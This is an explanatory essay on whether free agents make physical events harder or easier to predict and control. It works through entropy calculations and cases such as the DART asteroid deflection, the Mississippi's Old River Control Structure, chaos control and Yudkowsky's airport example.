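# Does an agent's free will make the world harder or easier to predict and control?

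## What do "free will", "predict" and "control" mean in this question?

Free will is the capacity to choose between alternative actions and to control the action one chooses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002) describes it as "a significant kind of control over one's actions" and traces the arguments about it back to Plato and Aristotle. Many of those arguments concern whether people have free will, and whether anybody deserves blame if they don't. A more practical question is whether agents with free will make the world around them harder or easier to predict and control.

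When nobody is near a boulder on a hillside above a road, a geologist can estimate its chances of coming down this winter from the slope, the soil and the rainfall. If a woman walks up to it with a crowbar, she might leave it alone, lever it into the ditch, or send it down the hill for fun. The geologist now has to forecast her choice too, and a soil survey won't help with that. But she can also decide where the boulder goes. If she wants it in the ditch, she can put it there, wedge it, and come back after a storm to check. Similarly, a farmer with a spade beside a river makes the water's course harder to forecast, but he can also dig a channel to direct it.

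Both descriptions are correct, so the answer turns on what exactly one means by "free will", "predict" and "control".

### What free will requires

An agent is a system that acts on its surroundings to bring about goals, in the light of what it takes to be true. The woman is an agent and the boulder isn't. Free will takes a bit more than that. The philosopher Christian List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, gives a checklist of three conditions. He takes each of them to be necessary for free will, and all of them together to be enough:

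- intentional agency: the agent acts towards goals, on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires;
- alternative possibilities: there is more than one course of action the agent could take;
- causal control: the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

Boulders and rivers aren't candidates for free will because they aren't agents. List (2019), in *The naturalistic case for free will part 2*, rules out rocks, tomatoes, armchairs and stoves for the same reason.

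List wants the conditions to distinguish between people's actions as a judge would. A judge attributes a premeditated crime to the offender's free will, but not harm that a sleepwalker causes by accident. The injury may be identical, but the sleepwalker had no intention to cause it, and so had no intention he could have changed to prevent it. List treats people who act under compulsion or while drunk in a similar way to the sleepwalker.

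List gives a more exact, two-part test for causal control. An intention is the "difference-making" cause of an action if the person would not have acted without it, and would still have acted with it in other similar circumstances. In his example, a committee member raises an arm to vote yes. The member would not have raised it without the intention to vote yes, but with that intention would have raised it even from a different chair. A knee that jerks when a doctor taps it with a hammer fails the test because it jerks whatever the person intends.

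Not everyone agrees that free will needs alternatives. Daniel Dennett, the philosopher on whose work List builds, pointed to Martin Luther, who faced a demand to reaffirm or renounce his criticism of the Catholic Church and supposedly answered that he could do no other. We regard that as a free choice, Dennett argued, although Luther apparently had only one option. List replies that Luther could have recanted. He would have had to abandon his values to do it, and he wasn't prepared to. That seems the better reading of the case, and it keeps "could not" apart from "would not", which is worth doing in any discussion of forecasts. (List also holds that a choice can be both free and predictable, which needs an argument of its own.)

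### Determinism and the positions on it

Determinism is the thesis that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes every later state. If it is true, what the woman does to the boulder this afternoon follows from the laws of nature and the state of the world long before her birth. Neither is up to her, so it seems her action isn't up to her either. Philosophers call this the Consequence Argument, and the main positions on free will respond to it differently.

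Compatibilists hold that free will can exist even if determinism is true. Some argue that a person in a deterministic world can still do otherwise in the sense that matters. Others deny that free will requires the ability to do otherwise, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) explains.

Libertarians, in the philosophical rather than political sense, hold that free will exists and requires determinism to be false. In a simple version from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will*, a person's reasons cause her decision, but until she makes it there is still a chance that she won't. The usual objection is that this makes the decision a matter of luck, because if two worlds are exactly alike until the moment of choice and she decides differently in each, nothing about her beforehand explains the difference.

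In *Free Will Skepticism in Law and Society*, Caruso, Shaw and Pereboom define free-will sceptics as those who take seriously the possibility that people lack the control that would make them truly deserve blame and praise. Some sceptics base their doubt on determinism. Others, the "hard incompatibilists", think chance would leave no more room for such control than determinism does.

Compatibilism is the majority view among professional philosophers. List cites a survey in which almost 60% of respondents chose it. PhilPeople's comparison of the survey's 2009 and 2020 rounds, which uses slightly different percentages, shows that compatibilism gained just under four points. It puts libertarianism at 12.8% and the denial of free will at 10.0%.

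List's own view is hard to place among these positions. In *Free will, determinism, and chance*, he calls it "compatibilist libertarianism". He agrees with libertarians that a free agent needs more than one possible future, but he thinks those futures only have to be possible at the level where we describe people as choosing. A complete description of every particle in the woman's body might allow only one next step, while a description of her beliefs, her aims and the tools in her hands allows several. This is because a huge number of particle arrangements fit the second description, and they don't all lead to the same next step.

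The critique *Compatibilist libertarianism* disputes this. It uses the "atomic slit case" to argue that physical facts do bear on what is possible for an agent, so determinism among the particles would rule out the agent's alternatives. This objection may well be right about free will, but List's distinction is useful for forecasting either way, because human forecasters only ever have the coarse description.

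The question about the boulder depends less on this dispute than one might expect. The dispute matters for what an ideal observer could know, meaning a being outside the world who knows every particle and every law and has unlimited power to calculate. If determinism is true, that observer could work out what the woman will do, but if she has the kind of freedom that the simple libertarian theory describes, the observer could at best give odds. The dispute also matters for whether this remaining element of chance would increase or reduce her control over her own action, and for whether she deserves thanks when the road stays clear.

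Determinism and predictability by humans or other finite agents are "not logically connected at all", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*. A deterministic system can be unpredictable to every forecaster inside the world, because tiny differences in its starting state grow into large ones. Parts of a world without determinism could still be highly predictable.

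Controlling things doesn't depend on the dispute either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility* (2018) separates the responsibility that sceptics deny from "take-charge" responsibility, which a person accepts, for example, by agreeing to organise a conference and then inviting the speakers and booking the rooms. A sceptic can grant that the woman has taken charge of the boulder. So for most questions about stones, rivers, promises and plans, it is enough that she is an agent, meaning that she has aims and some idea of how the world works, and acts on both.

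### Harder for whom to predict, and what?

To predict is to assign probabilities to future events based on the information one has. So "the woman makes things harder to predict" is incomplete unless we say who is predicting, what they are predicting and what they know.

The predictor might be an outside observer, such as the geologist, who watches and says nothing. It might be another agent, such as a neighbour who will clear the ditch if he expects her to fill it, while she tries to guess his plans. Or it might be the woman herself, who can settle what she will do by deciding.

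A prediction can be about an action or an outcome. Actions are what the agent does at each step, such as shoving a boulder, pausing, or putting a wedge under its left side. The outcome is the resulting state of the world, such as the boulder being in the ditch. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) makes the same distinction in its definition of agency, which was written for AI systems but fits people just as well. On that definition, an agent must be able to produce actions, represent how actions relate to outcomes, and adapt its behaviour when that relation changes so that it keeps doing well at its objective. In one of the paper's examples, an autonomous car acts by steering and braking, and has to model how these actions affect its position and speed. Someone could predict the car's steering well but its position badly, or the reverse.

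Prediction also depends on what the predictor knows about the agent's goal, abilities and circumstances. Knowing that the woman wants the road clear doesn't help much if she is alone and the boulder weighs four tonnes. A predictor who knows that she is strong and has a good crowbar still needs to know what she wants. Even someone who knows both her goal and her abilities may not know about her circumstances, such as that the ground froze last night.

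Entropy, a measure from information theory, puts a number on how uncertain a prediction leaves the predictor. If the predictor gives probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots, p_n$ to the possible results, the entropy in bits is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

For a fair coin, each side has probability 1/2, and $-\log_2(1/2) = 1$, so the entropy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 bit. For a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, the entropy is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322, or about 0.47 bits. Tails is a big surprise, but it is too rare to raise the average to 1 bit. If the predictor is certain of the result, the entropy is 0.

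Suppose a hiker sees the woman standing beside the boulder and thinks there is a 50% chance that she will move it. His uncertainty is 1 bit. Her brother, who has listened to her complain about the boulder for weeks, puts the chance at 90%, which makes his uncertainty 0.47 bits. Both are predicting the same action, so how unpredictable she is depends on who is predicting.

The entropy this formula gives depends on how finely the predictor divides up the possibilities. If the hiker asks which of eight equally likely spots the boulder will end up in, rather than whether it will move, his entropy rises from 1 bit to 3 because he has asked a finer question, so comparing the two numbers doesn't show that the boulder has become harder to predict. Entropy also measures how unsure the predictor is, not how wrong. The brother may be confident that she will move the boulder and be mistaken, perhaps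 because she has decided to leave it where it is.

### Control, and changing things by accident

Control is the ability to bring an outcome into a target range despite disturbances, which are outside influences that would otherwise push the outcome away from the target. If the woman's target is for the boulder to be in the ditch and still there in spring, the disturbances include rain, frost and cattle. She has control to the extent that the boulder ends up in the ditch across the range of weather and cattle she is likely to meet.

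Controlling something takes much more than having an effect on it. Suppose the hiker leans on the boulder to tie his boot and sends it down the slope. He has changed the hillside a lot but controlled nothing, even if the boulder happens to roll into the ditch, because he had no target and would have corrected nothing if it had rolled onto the road. Having a target isn't enough either. Someone who kicks the boulder downhill hoping to hit the ditch, and does, gets what he wanted but hasn't controlled the boulder, because on most days he would have missed.

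List's two-part test for causal control extends quite naturally from actions to outcomes. An agent controls where a boulder ends up if a different aim would have put it somewhere else, and the same aim under slightly different conditions would have put it in the same place. The accidental hiker fails the first part, and the lucky kicker fails the second. But List's condition covers only the agent's own actions, so the woman can have perfect control of her arms and none of a four-tonne boulder. Free will, on his definition, gives her control over what she does, and how far that control extends into the world depends on her strength, tools and knowledge.

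Even controlling one's own arms involves disturbances. *Voluntary motion, biological computation, and free will* considers the possibility that the system that produces a bodily movement is highly indeterministic, and that continual correction, guided by the body's sense of its own position, keeps the movement on course. The paper argues that these corrections are the basis for one of the strongest arguments for free will, whether or not the phenomena around them are deterministic, because we explain these corrections primarily by goals. For example, we say that Mary is turning the corner because she is going to the store.

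Having a goal and correcting errors is not enough for free will, though, since a thermostat does both. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) applies the standard conditions for agency to a thermostat: it must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. The paper argues that whether a thermostat meets these conditions depends on the chosen frame of reference. List sees no reason to credit a thermostat with free will. He allows that one could describe it as "believing" that the room is too cold and "choosing" to turn on the heating, but a mechanical explanation works equally well and is arguably simpler.

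By the definition of control, the thermostat still controls the room's temperature well, although somebody else sets the target. The woman on the hillside chooses her own target as well as pursuing it, so a forecaster who is sure of the woman's skill with a crowbar still has to find out what the woman wants.

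## Does an agent who can move stones and rivers make physical events harder to forecast?

Whether the agent makes an event harder to forecast depends mostly on how well the forecaster knows the agent's goal and how regular the event was before anyone interfered. A small calculation about the boulder shows both effects.

Imagine that the boulder is about to come loose, and that the slope gives it a 90% chance of rolling left and a 10% chance of rolling right. With nobody around, the geologist's uncertainty is 0.47 bits, as it was for the biased coin. Then the woman arrives with her crowbar. Whichever way she wants the boulder to go, she succeeds 95% of the time. If the geologist thinks she is equally likely to want left or right, the chance of left becomes

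$$0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.05 = 0.5$$

and the uncertainty goes up to 1 bit. Everything the geologist knew about the slope has stopped being useful. But if she mentions that she wants the boulder to go right, the geologist can give right a 95% chance, and the uncertainty falls to about 0.29 bits, which is lower than before she came.

| Situation | Chance of rolling left | Observer's uncertainty |
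|---|---|---|
| Nobody there | 90% | 0.47 bits |
| Woman there, goal unknown | 50% | 1 bit |
| Woman there, observer knows she wants left | 95% | 0.29 bits |
| Woman there, observer knows she wants right | 5% | 0.29 bits |

The woman can't forecast the result any better than a geologist who knows her goal, because her crowbar slips 5% of the time and she can't tell when it will. But she can choose which side to aim for, and by aiming right she raises the boulder's chance of going right from 10% to 95%. Entropy doesn't measure this control, because it is the same for a 95% chance of left as for a 95% chance of right.

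A rough idea of her goal doesn't help the geologist much. If the geologist assigns probability $q$ to her wanting left, the chance of left is $0.05 + 0.9q$, which exceeds the original 90% only if $q$ is above about 0.944. A geologist who is 90% sure that she wants left has 0.58 bits of uncertainty, and would have forecast better if she had not intervened.

The slope matters too. If the boulder sits on a ridge and is equally likely to fall either way, the uncertainty is 1 bit without her. She can't make it any worse, because 1 bit is the most that two possible results allow, and any hint about her goal makes it better. So an agent does the most damage to forecasts of things that were regular to begin with. (This assumes that left and right are the only options. She might also break the boulder up and take it home for a rockery, which the geologist may not have thought of.)

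### An asteroid

Orbits are highly regular. Dimorphos is a moonlet about 150 metres across that orbits a larger asteroid, Didymos. On 26 September 2022, NASA deliberately crashed its Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART) spacecraft into Dimorphos to find out whether people could deflect an asteroid this way. The spacecraft hit the moonlet head-on to slow it down and move it into a smaller orbit that takes less time to complete.

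*Orbital Period Change of Dimorphos Due to the DART Kinetic Impact* (Thomas, Naidu and colleagues, 2023) gives the orbital period before the crash as 11.92148 hours, with an uncertainty of 0.00013 hours, or about half a second. If NASA had left Dimorphos alone, astronomers could presumably have kept forecasting its next few orbits about that accurately.

The plan to hit it with a spacecraft made the forecast much less precise. If the spacecraft transferred only its own momentum, the period would fall by roughly seven minutes. Simulations with other assumptions gave a fall of over 40 minutes. To the nearest minute, the forecast went from one possible answer to about 33. A forecaster who thought them all equally likely would have an uncertainty of $\log_2 33$, or about 5 bits.

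Most of this uncertainty came from debris. When a spacecraft hits a loose pile of rock, rubble flies back out of the hole, and the recoil gives the asteroid an extra push, much as a rifle kicks when it fires. Researchers describe the total push with a momentum enhancement factor, $\beta$. If everything happens along one line, then

$$M\,\Delta v = \beta\, m\, U$$

where $M$ is the mass of the asteroid, $\Delta v$ is its change in speed, $m$ is the mass of the spacecraft and $U$ is the speed at which it hits. If $\beta$ is 1, the debris adds nothing. If it is above 2, the debris contributes more momentum than the spacecraft did, as *Momentum Transfer from the DART Mission Kinetic Impact on Asteroid Dimorphos* (2023) explains. Simulations before the crash gave values as high as five or six, depending on things like the strength of the material, and nobody had yet seen Dimorphos up close. *Libration-induced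 Orbit Period Variations Following the DART Impact* (2021) found that the change in period would rise almost in a straight line with $\beta$, starting from about nine minutes (rather than seven) at a $\beta$ of 1. So ignorance about the rubble carried straight over into ignorance about the orbit.

About 12 hours after the crash, radar gave the first estimate of how much the orbital period had fallen, which was 36 minutes, give or take 15. After two weeks of observations, Thomas and colleagues measured the new period as 11.372 hours, which is 33 minutes shorter than before the crash, give or take one minute.

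IT-Online's *Hera reveals stadium-sized crater from controlled asteroid impact* (2026) describes the impact's effect as much greater than predicted. The effect was nearly five times what the crash would have produced without the added push from debris, but it was well within the wide range that modellers had published beforehand.

They were vague only about the exact number, though. According to Science News Explores' *NASA’s DART spacecraft changed 2 asteroids’ orbit around the sun*, mission leaders aimed to cut 73 seconds from the orbit. They cut 27 times as much. Even the seven-minute forecast was well above the goal, so anyone who expected the spacecraft to hit could be almost certain of success without knowing anything about the rubble. Before NASA planned the mission, it would have been very strange to forecast a 73-second fall in the period. The decision to fly the mission made a fall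 of at least that size nearly certain, but it also made the precise period much harder to predict. It could do both because the mission's leaders set a goal low enough to allow for what they didn't know.

The crash also had effects that the mission wasn't aiming for. *NASA's asteroid-smashing DART spacecraft hit so hard* reports that it changed the speed at which the pair of asteroids travels around the Sun by about 11.7 micrometres per second. Rahil Makadia, who led that research, told Scientific American that his team had thought of this effect before the crash but didn't know how large it would be or whether anyone could measure it. Thomas and colleagues found no change in the rotation period of Didymos, which the spacecraft never touched, to within about five seconds, but *A change of the rotation period of asteroid (65803) Didymos* (2026) found one using far more precise data. The debris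 also pushed Dimorphos partly sideways, and *High-Speed Boulders and the Debris Field in DART Ejecta* (2025) estimates that this may have tilted its orbit by about 0.85 degrees.

The European Space Agency (ESA) sent the Hera spacecraft to examine the results. It began close operations in early November 2026, and ESA presented the first detailed images on 25 November. Scientists had disagreed about whether Dimorphos would have a crater, a new shape or no obvious change. Patrick Michel, who leads Hera's science, said the answer was "all three at once", according to IT-Online. One face is now a flattened crater the size of a sports stadium, spanning the asteroid's whole width, while the boulder fields elsewhere look as they did in 2022. Dimorphos is also tumbling, and hundreds of boulders a few metres across are orbiting the pair.

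This was a useful test of some earlier forecasts. SpaceWar reports that one team ran around 250 simulations of the first two hours after impact, each taking about a week and a half. The team kept known values fixed, such as the spacecraft's mass, and varied unknown ones, such as how closely the boulders were packed. The runs that best matched the observations suggested that Dimorphos was a weak pile of rubble. Simulations in the Hera mission's *Physical properties of asteroid Dimorphos as derived from the DART impact* indicated that the crash had deformed and resurfaced the whole body, and that Hera might find a reshaped asteroid rather than a well-defined crater. Dimorphos does have a new shape, but it also has a crater, and its untouched boulder fields don't fit very well with resurfacing of the whole body.

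The mass of Dimorphos was still unknown at the end of November. Without it, the equation above gives only a range for $\beta$. *Ejecta Evolution Following a Planned Impact into an Asteroid* (2023) cites a value of 3.6, which assumes that the two asteroids are equally dense. *The Dynamical State of the Didymos System* (2025) gives a range of 2.2 to 4.9, depending on the density of Dimorphos. *DART ejecta reveal the recoil momentum budget of a kinetic impact* (2026) instead sets out how to derive the mass from the momentum of the debris.

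ESA planned to bring Hera within about 13 kilometres of the asteroid in December, and then to release two shoebox-sized satellites, on 6 and 30 January 2027 according to Red Uno's *Estudiarán el asteroide cuya órbita fue desviada por la NASA* (2026). The flight team first has to account for the boulders that NASA's successful deflection left in orbit. But a good measurement of the asteroid's mass would narrow the forecast for the next asteroid that people choose to hit.

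### A river

NASA disturbed something regular. On the Mississippi, engineers have spent more than sixty years preventing a change that geologists expected.

Over the past several thousand years, the Mississippi has repeatedly switched to a shorter, steeper route to the Gulf of Mexico. By the early 1950s, a switch to the Atchafalaya River seemed close. The Atchafalaya drew water from the Mississippi through Old River, a channel in Louisiana, and reaches the Gulf in less than half the distance. Its share of the water was growing, and the extra water scoured its bed wider and deeper, which let in still more. In a 1952 report for the US Army Corps of Engineers, the geologist Harold Fisk forecast that the Atchafalaya would capture the Mississippi's main flow between 1965 and 1975 if nobody intervened. Baton Rouge and New Orleans would then have had a much smaller river, with salt water moving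 up it from the Gulf.

In 1954 Congress intervened by authorising the Corps to hold the split at roughly its 1950 level, with about 30% of the combined annual flow of the Mississippi and the Red River going down the Atchafalaya and the other 70% staying in the Mississippi. By 1963 the Corps had dammed the old channel and was passing the water through gates, as part of what is now the Old River Control Structure.

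For an ordinary year, this made the river easier to forecast. Someone in 1952 who wanted to know the Atchafalaya's share of the water in 1990 had to estimate how fast a riverbed would erode over four decades. After 1963 the best guess was 30%. Congress had put this goal into law, so observers knew it, like the geologist who knows what the woman with the crowbar wants.

The engineers were less certain to reach the goal. During the great flood of 1973, water scoured a deep hole beneath the main structure and brought down one of the walls that guided the flow into it. The structure survived, and the Corps filled the hole with rock and grout. It later added a second set of gates, the Auxiliary Structure, completed in 1986.

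That flood also showed how control can change the kind of uncertainty people face. Without the gates, the river would probably have switched course over years, with plenty of warning. With them, the split hardly changes from year to year, but a failure could send much of the river down the Atchafalaya during a single flood. Raphael Kazmann and David Johnson of Louisiana State University, in *If the Old River Control Structure Fails?* (1980), thought the river would eventually switch to the Atchafalaya and only the date was uncertain. They may be right in the long run, but the date depends on what people do.

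Suppose, for illustration, that the structure has a 0.5% chance of failing permanently each year. The chance that it fails within 75 years is then about 31%. If poor upkeep raises the annual risk to 1%, the chance over 75 years is about 53%. A few tight budgets could easily raise the annual risk by that much.

Congress could also change the target. John McPhee's 1987 essay *Atchafalaya* describes how people who fish, farm and ship goods along the two rivers press the Corps for different amounts of water in different places. So a hydrologist forecasting where the Mississippi will meet the sea in 2100 has to consider federal spending and Louisiana politics as well as sediment and rainfall.

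### The Sun

The physicist David Deutsch makes the same kind of argument about the Sun in *The Fabric of Reality*. The standard theory of stars implies that the Sun will shine steadily for another five billion years or so and then swell to about a hundred times its present diameter, which would destroy the Earth. Our descendants, if there are any, might want to prevent this, and no known law of physics rules that out. Deutsch writes that, in broad terms, they would have to remove matter from the Sun.

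If they did, the theory's prediction for this star would be wrong, even though its account of gravity and nuclear reactions was correct. Deutsch concludes that nobody can forecast the Sun's future without taking a position on the future of life on Earth. The Sun's colour in ten billion years depends on the outcomes of wars and on how people treat their children, but not on the chemistry of Jupiter.

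One might think that humans are simply too small to matter here. Deutsch replies that size is a bad guide. By his figures, the whole human race weighed about ten million tonnes in the third century BC, when people built a Great Wall that weighs about three hundred million. Today a few dozen people can dig out a million-tonne railway cutting. They manage this through knowledge rather than weight, he argues, and knowledge can keep growing. (The Sun is still a good deal bigger than a railway cutting.)

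Deutsch argues that even a pessimist who expects humanity to die out long before it can do anything to a star is using a view about people to forecast the star. That expectation comes from a theory about human affairs, perhaps that scientific knowledge has outrun moral knowledge, rather than from the laws of physics.

This seems right as far as it goes, but it leaves the astronomers' work intact. They can give a conditional forecast, meaning a forecast of what will happen if a stated decision is taken or a stated condition holds. In this case it is that the Sun will become a red giant if nobody interferes with it. Our descendants could stop the Sun from swelling without making that forecast false. The unconditional forecast combines it with a view about people:

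$$P(\text{giant}) = P(\text{giant} \mid \text{no interference})\,P(\text{no interference}) + P(\text{giant} \mid \text{interference})\,P(\text{interference})$$

Physics provides most of what anyone needs to estimate the two conditional probabilities, but it doesn't provide the chance of interference, which is where Deutsch's point applies. How much his point matters depends on how large that chance is. Someone who puts it at one in a million has taken a position on the future of humanity, as Deutsch says they must, but can then use the standard forecast almost unchanged. The standard forecast has so far worked for every star that astronomers have studied. Deutsch notes that the observations are consistent with no intelligent life existing outside the solar system.

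Conditional forecasts are usually the useful ones for people deciding what to do. Congress needed to know what the Mississippi would do if nobody built anything, and NASA needed to know what Dimorphos would do if a spacecraft hit it. Someone still has to think of the options. Deutsch imagines an oracle that can predict the result of any experiment but explains nothing. It could predict that your spaceship would explode on take-off, but it couldn't design a better one.

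Acting on a conditional forecast can make it impossible to check. Fisk's forecast may well have been correct, but the dam was in place by 1965, so nobody can know whether the river would have switched when he expected.

### The weather

Stars and orbits are fairly easy to forecast until somebody interferes. The weather is hard to forecast even without interference, so agents might make it more predictable, as they can with a boulder on a ridge. The mathematician John von Neumann, who led the project that produced the first successful computer weather forecast, hoped they would. The physicist Freeman Dyson heard him talk about this at Princeton around 1950 and summed up the idea as "All stable processes we shall predict. All unstable processes we shall control." Today in Science History's *Unstable Quotes* traces the line to Dyson's book *Infinite in All Directions* and notes that it is Dyson's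 description of von Neumann's idea, not a direct quotation.

Small disturbances die out in a stable process, so a big enough computer can predict it. An unstable process magnifies them, which ruins the forecast but also lets a small push in the right place have a large effect. The project aimed at both forecasting and control from the beginning. According to Martin's *Numerical Weather Prediction from The Mind of von Neumann to Reality*, the engineer Vladimir Zworykin had drafted a proposal for both by October 1945, with von Neumann's input, before the first electronic computer was finished. The first forecasts, in 1950, took about 24 hours of computing to predict one day ahead.

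In *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955), von Neumann suggested that people could change a local climate by spreading a thin layer of coloured particles over ice, so that it would reflect less sunlight and melt. He thought this would cost about as much as building a railway system or another major industry, and that people would probably begin intervening in the climate within a few decades. This kind of control would require predicting the effects in detail, which he considered the main difficulty but expected science to make possible soon.

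In the same book, Dyson objected that von Neumann hadn't accounted for chaos. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz showed in 1963 that in some simple systems, starting states that differ only slightly can develop into very different ones. If errors in a forecast double every two days, an error grows about a thousandfold in 20 days, so instruments a thousand times as accurate would extend forecasts by only 20 days. Martin puts the practical limit for weather forecasts at a couple of weeks, however powerful computers become. Dyson argued that chaos also prevents control. A small push changes the weather, but only from one chaotic course to another, and there may be no calm, predictable course nearby to push it onto.

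That turned out to be too pessimistic, at least for simple systems. In *Controlling Chaos* (1990), Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke pointed out that chaotic motion typically contains a huge number of regular, repeating patterns. These patterns are all unstable, so the system never stays in one, but it keeps passing close to them. The paper's method is to pick one pattern, wait until the system comes near it, and then make a small adjustment at each step to keep it there.

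A standard example of chaos shows how this works. Let $x_n$ be the size of an insect population in year $n$, as a fraction of some maximum, and let it change according to

$$x_{n+1} = r\,x_n(1 - x_n)$$

where $r$ is a growth rate. When $r$ is 3.9, the population jumps around from year to year and never settles. There is one value, $x^* = 1 - 1/r \approx 0.7436$, at which it would stay the same for ever, but any small deviation grows by a factor of about 1.9 each year and switches sides.

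Now give a farmer the ability to adjust $r$ very slightly, perhaps by changing how much food is available. Close to $x^*$, next year's deviation is roughly

$$-1.9 \times (\text{this year's deviation}) + 0.19 \times (\text{change in } r)$$

The farmer can make this zero by changing $r$ by about ten times this year's deviation. If the population is 0.005 too high, doing nothing would leave it almost 0.01 too low next year. Raising $r$ from 3.9 to 3.95 brings it to within 0.0002 of the target, and the following year $r$ needs adjusting by only about 0.002. From then on, tiny changes keep the otherwise chaotic population steady, and anyone who knows what the farmer is doing can forecast it easily.

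Ott, Grebogi and Yorke demonstrated their method on a slightly more complicated system with two variables. Other researchers soon applied the method to a real system, a magnetic ribbon that bent chaotically in a changing magnetic field. The smaller the adjustments, the longer the controller has to wait for the system to come close enough for them to work. The controller also has to measure the system's state at every step, since an error left alone would grow.

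In *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor* (2022), Takemasa Miyoshi and Qiwen Sun tried something similar on a toy version of the weather, Lorenz's three-variable model of moving air. The model's path loops around one "wing" for a while before switching unpredictably to the other. Miyoshi and Sun let one run of the model stand in for nature, and their forecasting system made batches of forecasts using only noisy measurements of that run. When the forecasts showed a switch, the system gave the run a small push. This kept the path in the chosen wing, and when the system forecast further ahead, it needed pushes of less than 3% of the size of the measurement errors. In 2023 Sun, Miyoshi and Serge Richard used the same approach to reduce the number of extreme events in a model with 40 variables.

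These experiments count against Dyson's claim that small pushes can only produce more chaos. The path inside one wing is still chaotic, but the controller determines which wing the system will be in. That may be all anybody cares about, just as a city that wants to avoid a flood doesn't need to choose the exact rainfall.

Real weather is much harder to control. Forecasting models of the atmosphere have many millions of variables and are never an exact copy of it, whereas in these experiments "nature" obeyed equations that the forecasters already knew. The experimenters could also push "nature" by changing a number, but nobody has a machine that can shift the wind and temperature over a large area by a chosen amount at short notice. It would also be difficult to tell whether a push had worked, because there is no second atmosphere to leave alone for comparison. Von Neumann made a similar complaint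 about the rainmakers of the 1950s, who scattered chemicals into clouds that might have rained anyway.

He also warned that intervening in one region could critically affect another a quarter of the way around the globe. Forecasters there would face the same problem as the geologist who sees a stranger with a crowbar, and they might not even know that anyone had intervened.

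## How can an outcome be predictable when the actions leading to it are not?

This can happen when an agent wants the outcome, is skilled enough to get it, and adapts its actions to circumstances that the forecaster can't foresee. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and reasoning, gives two examples in his 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence*.

In one example, the chess champion Garry Kasparov plays against "Mr. G", a grandmaster who isn't in the running for world champion. Yudkowsky is a much weaker player than either. To guess Kasparov's next move, he can only choose the best move he can find, and he would make the same guess for Mr. G in the same position. So his belief that Kasparov is the better player doesn't change his forecast of any move. It does change his forecast of the result, because he gives most of the probability to the huge class of final positions in which Kasparov has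 won.

Suppose that before each of Kasparov's moves, eight options look equally likely to an observer. That is 3 bits of uncertainty per move, or 120 bits over a game of 40 moves. If the observer gives Kasparov an 85% chance of winning, a 10% chance of drawing and a 5% chance of losing, the uncertainty about the result is only 0.75 bits. Most of this difference arises because a game has only three possible results but far more possible sequences of moves. A fairer comparison is with someone who has never heard of either player and thinks the three results are equally likely. That person has 1.58 bits of uncertainty about the result, and knowing who Kasparov is removes about half of it.

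In the other example, a friend drives Yudkowsky to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict whether the friend will turn left, right or go straight on at each junction, but he is confident that they will reach the airport. His flight leaves soon, so he wouldn't get into the car otherwise. He would be just as confident if the friend lived on the other side of the city and had to make completely different turns.

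If a coin starts on heads and somebody turns it over once a minute, it will show heads after a hundred minutes, and we can work that out without imagining each turn. We can use the same rule to predict what the coin will show at minute 37, whereas Yudkowsky's rule for the car lets him predict the destination but almost nothing about the journey.

To use it, he has to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get him there, and knows this city well enough. The last is a fact about the friend and the city together, since the same person might get lost in Osaka. He doesn't need a street map or the address they are leaving from, and he doesn't need to know which streets the friend knows. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby recommended this kind of partial knowledge for any system too large to know completely. An engineer can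 build a sound bridge by treating the girders as units and ignoring their atoms.

### Romeo and the iron filings

The psychologist William James described the same pattern in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). Iron filings fly towards a magnet, but if someone covers the magnet's poles with a card, the filings press against the card for ever instead of going round it. Romeo, who wants Juliet, goes to her just as directly if nothing is in the way, but if somebody builds a wall between them, he climbs it. Accidents determine whether the filings' fixed path takes them to the magnet, while Romeo will change his path as often as he needs to reach his fixed end.

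James also compared air bubbles with a frog. Bubbles that rise through water into an upturned jar stay trapped there. A frog in the same place swims up, bumps into the glass, explores, and eventually swims down and out under the rim. James took the pursuit of future ends, and the choice of means to reach them, as the mark of a mind.

Some physiologists of his time applied this test to headless frogs. When they put acid on a frog's right knee, it wiped the acid off with its right foot. If they had cut off that foot, the frog often used the left one. Pflüger and Lewes argued that a mere mechanism would have kept moving the stump, so the movement must have had a purpose. James didn't commit himself to their conclusion, and nobody needs to accept it to forecast whether the acid will come off.

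Dennett developed this way of forecasting into a general method, which he called the intentional stance. The forecaster treats something as a rational agent and works out what it probably believes, given its situation, and what it probably wants. The forecaster then predicts that it will do whatever would best serve those wants if those beliefs were true. Dennett contrasted this with the physical stance, which predicts from the laws of physics and what a thing is made of, and the design stance, which predicts that a thing will do what its makers designed it to do. Most people take the design stance toward an alarm clock when they trust it to ring at seven without knowing how it works.

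A chess computer shows why the intentional stance is useful. Predicting its moves from the physics of its circuits would be hopeless, and predicting them from its program would take an expert a long time. But using the stance, anyone who knows the rules can predict that it will take a queen that its opponent leaves undefended for no reason. They can't predict which of five good moves it will choose, but they can still predict that it will probably beat a beginner.

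A known goal also makes some actions predictable. If the only route to the airport is over one bridge, Yudkowsky can predict that his friend will cross it. The friend's actions are hard to predict only when there are several sensible ways to reach the goal, or when the best way depends on something Yudkowsky doesn't know, such as roadworks.

### Pinballs and coins

One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay objected that nobody can easily calculate a pinball's path off all the bumpers, but everybody knows the ball will end up in the hole in the middle, and that doesn't make gravity intelligent.

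The best reply is that the ball and the friend respond differently to obstacles. If you block the hole, the ball comes to rest somewhere else and the forecast is wrong. If the police close the main road to the airport, the friend takes another road and still gets there, as predicted. Another commenter pointed out that water can't flow uphill a little in order to flow downhill a lot later. The friend, however, will drive half a mile away from the airport to get onto the motorway.

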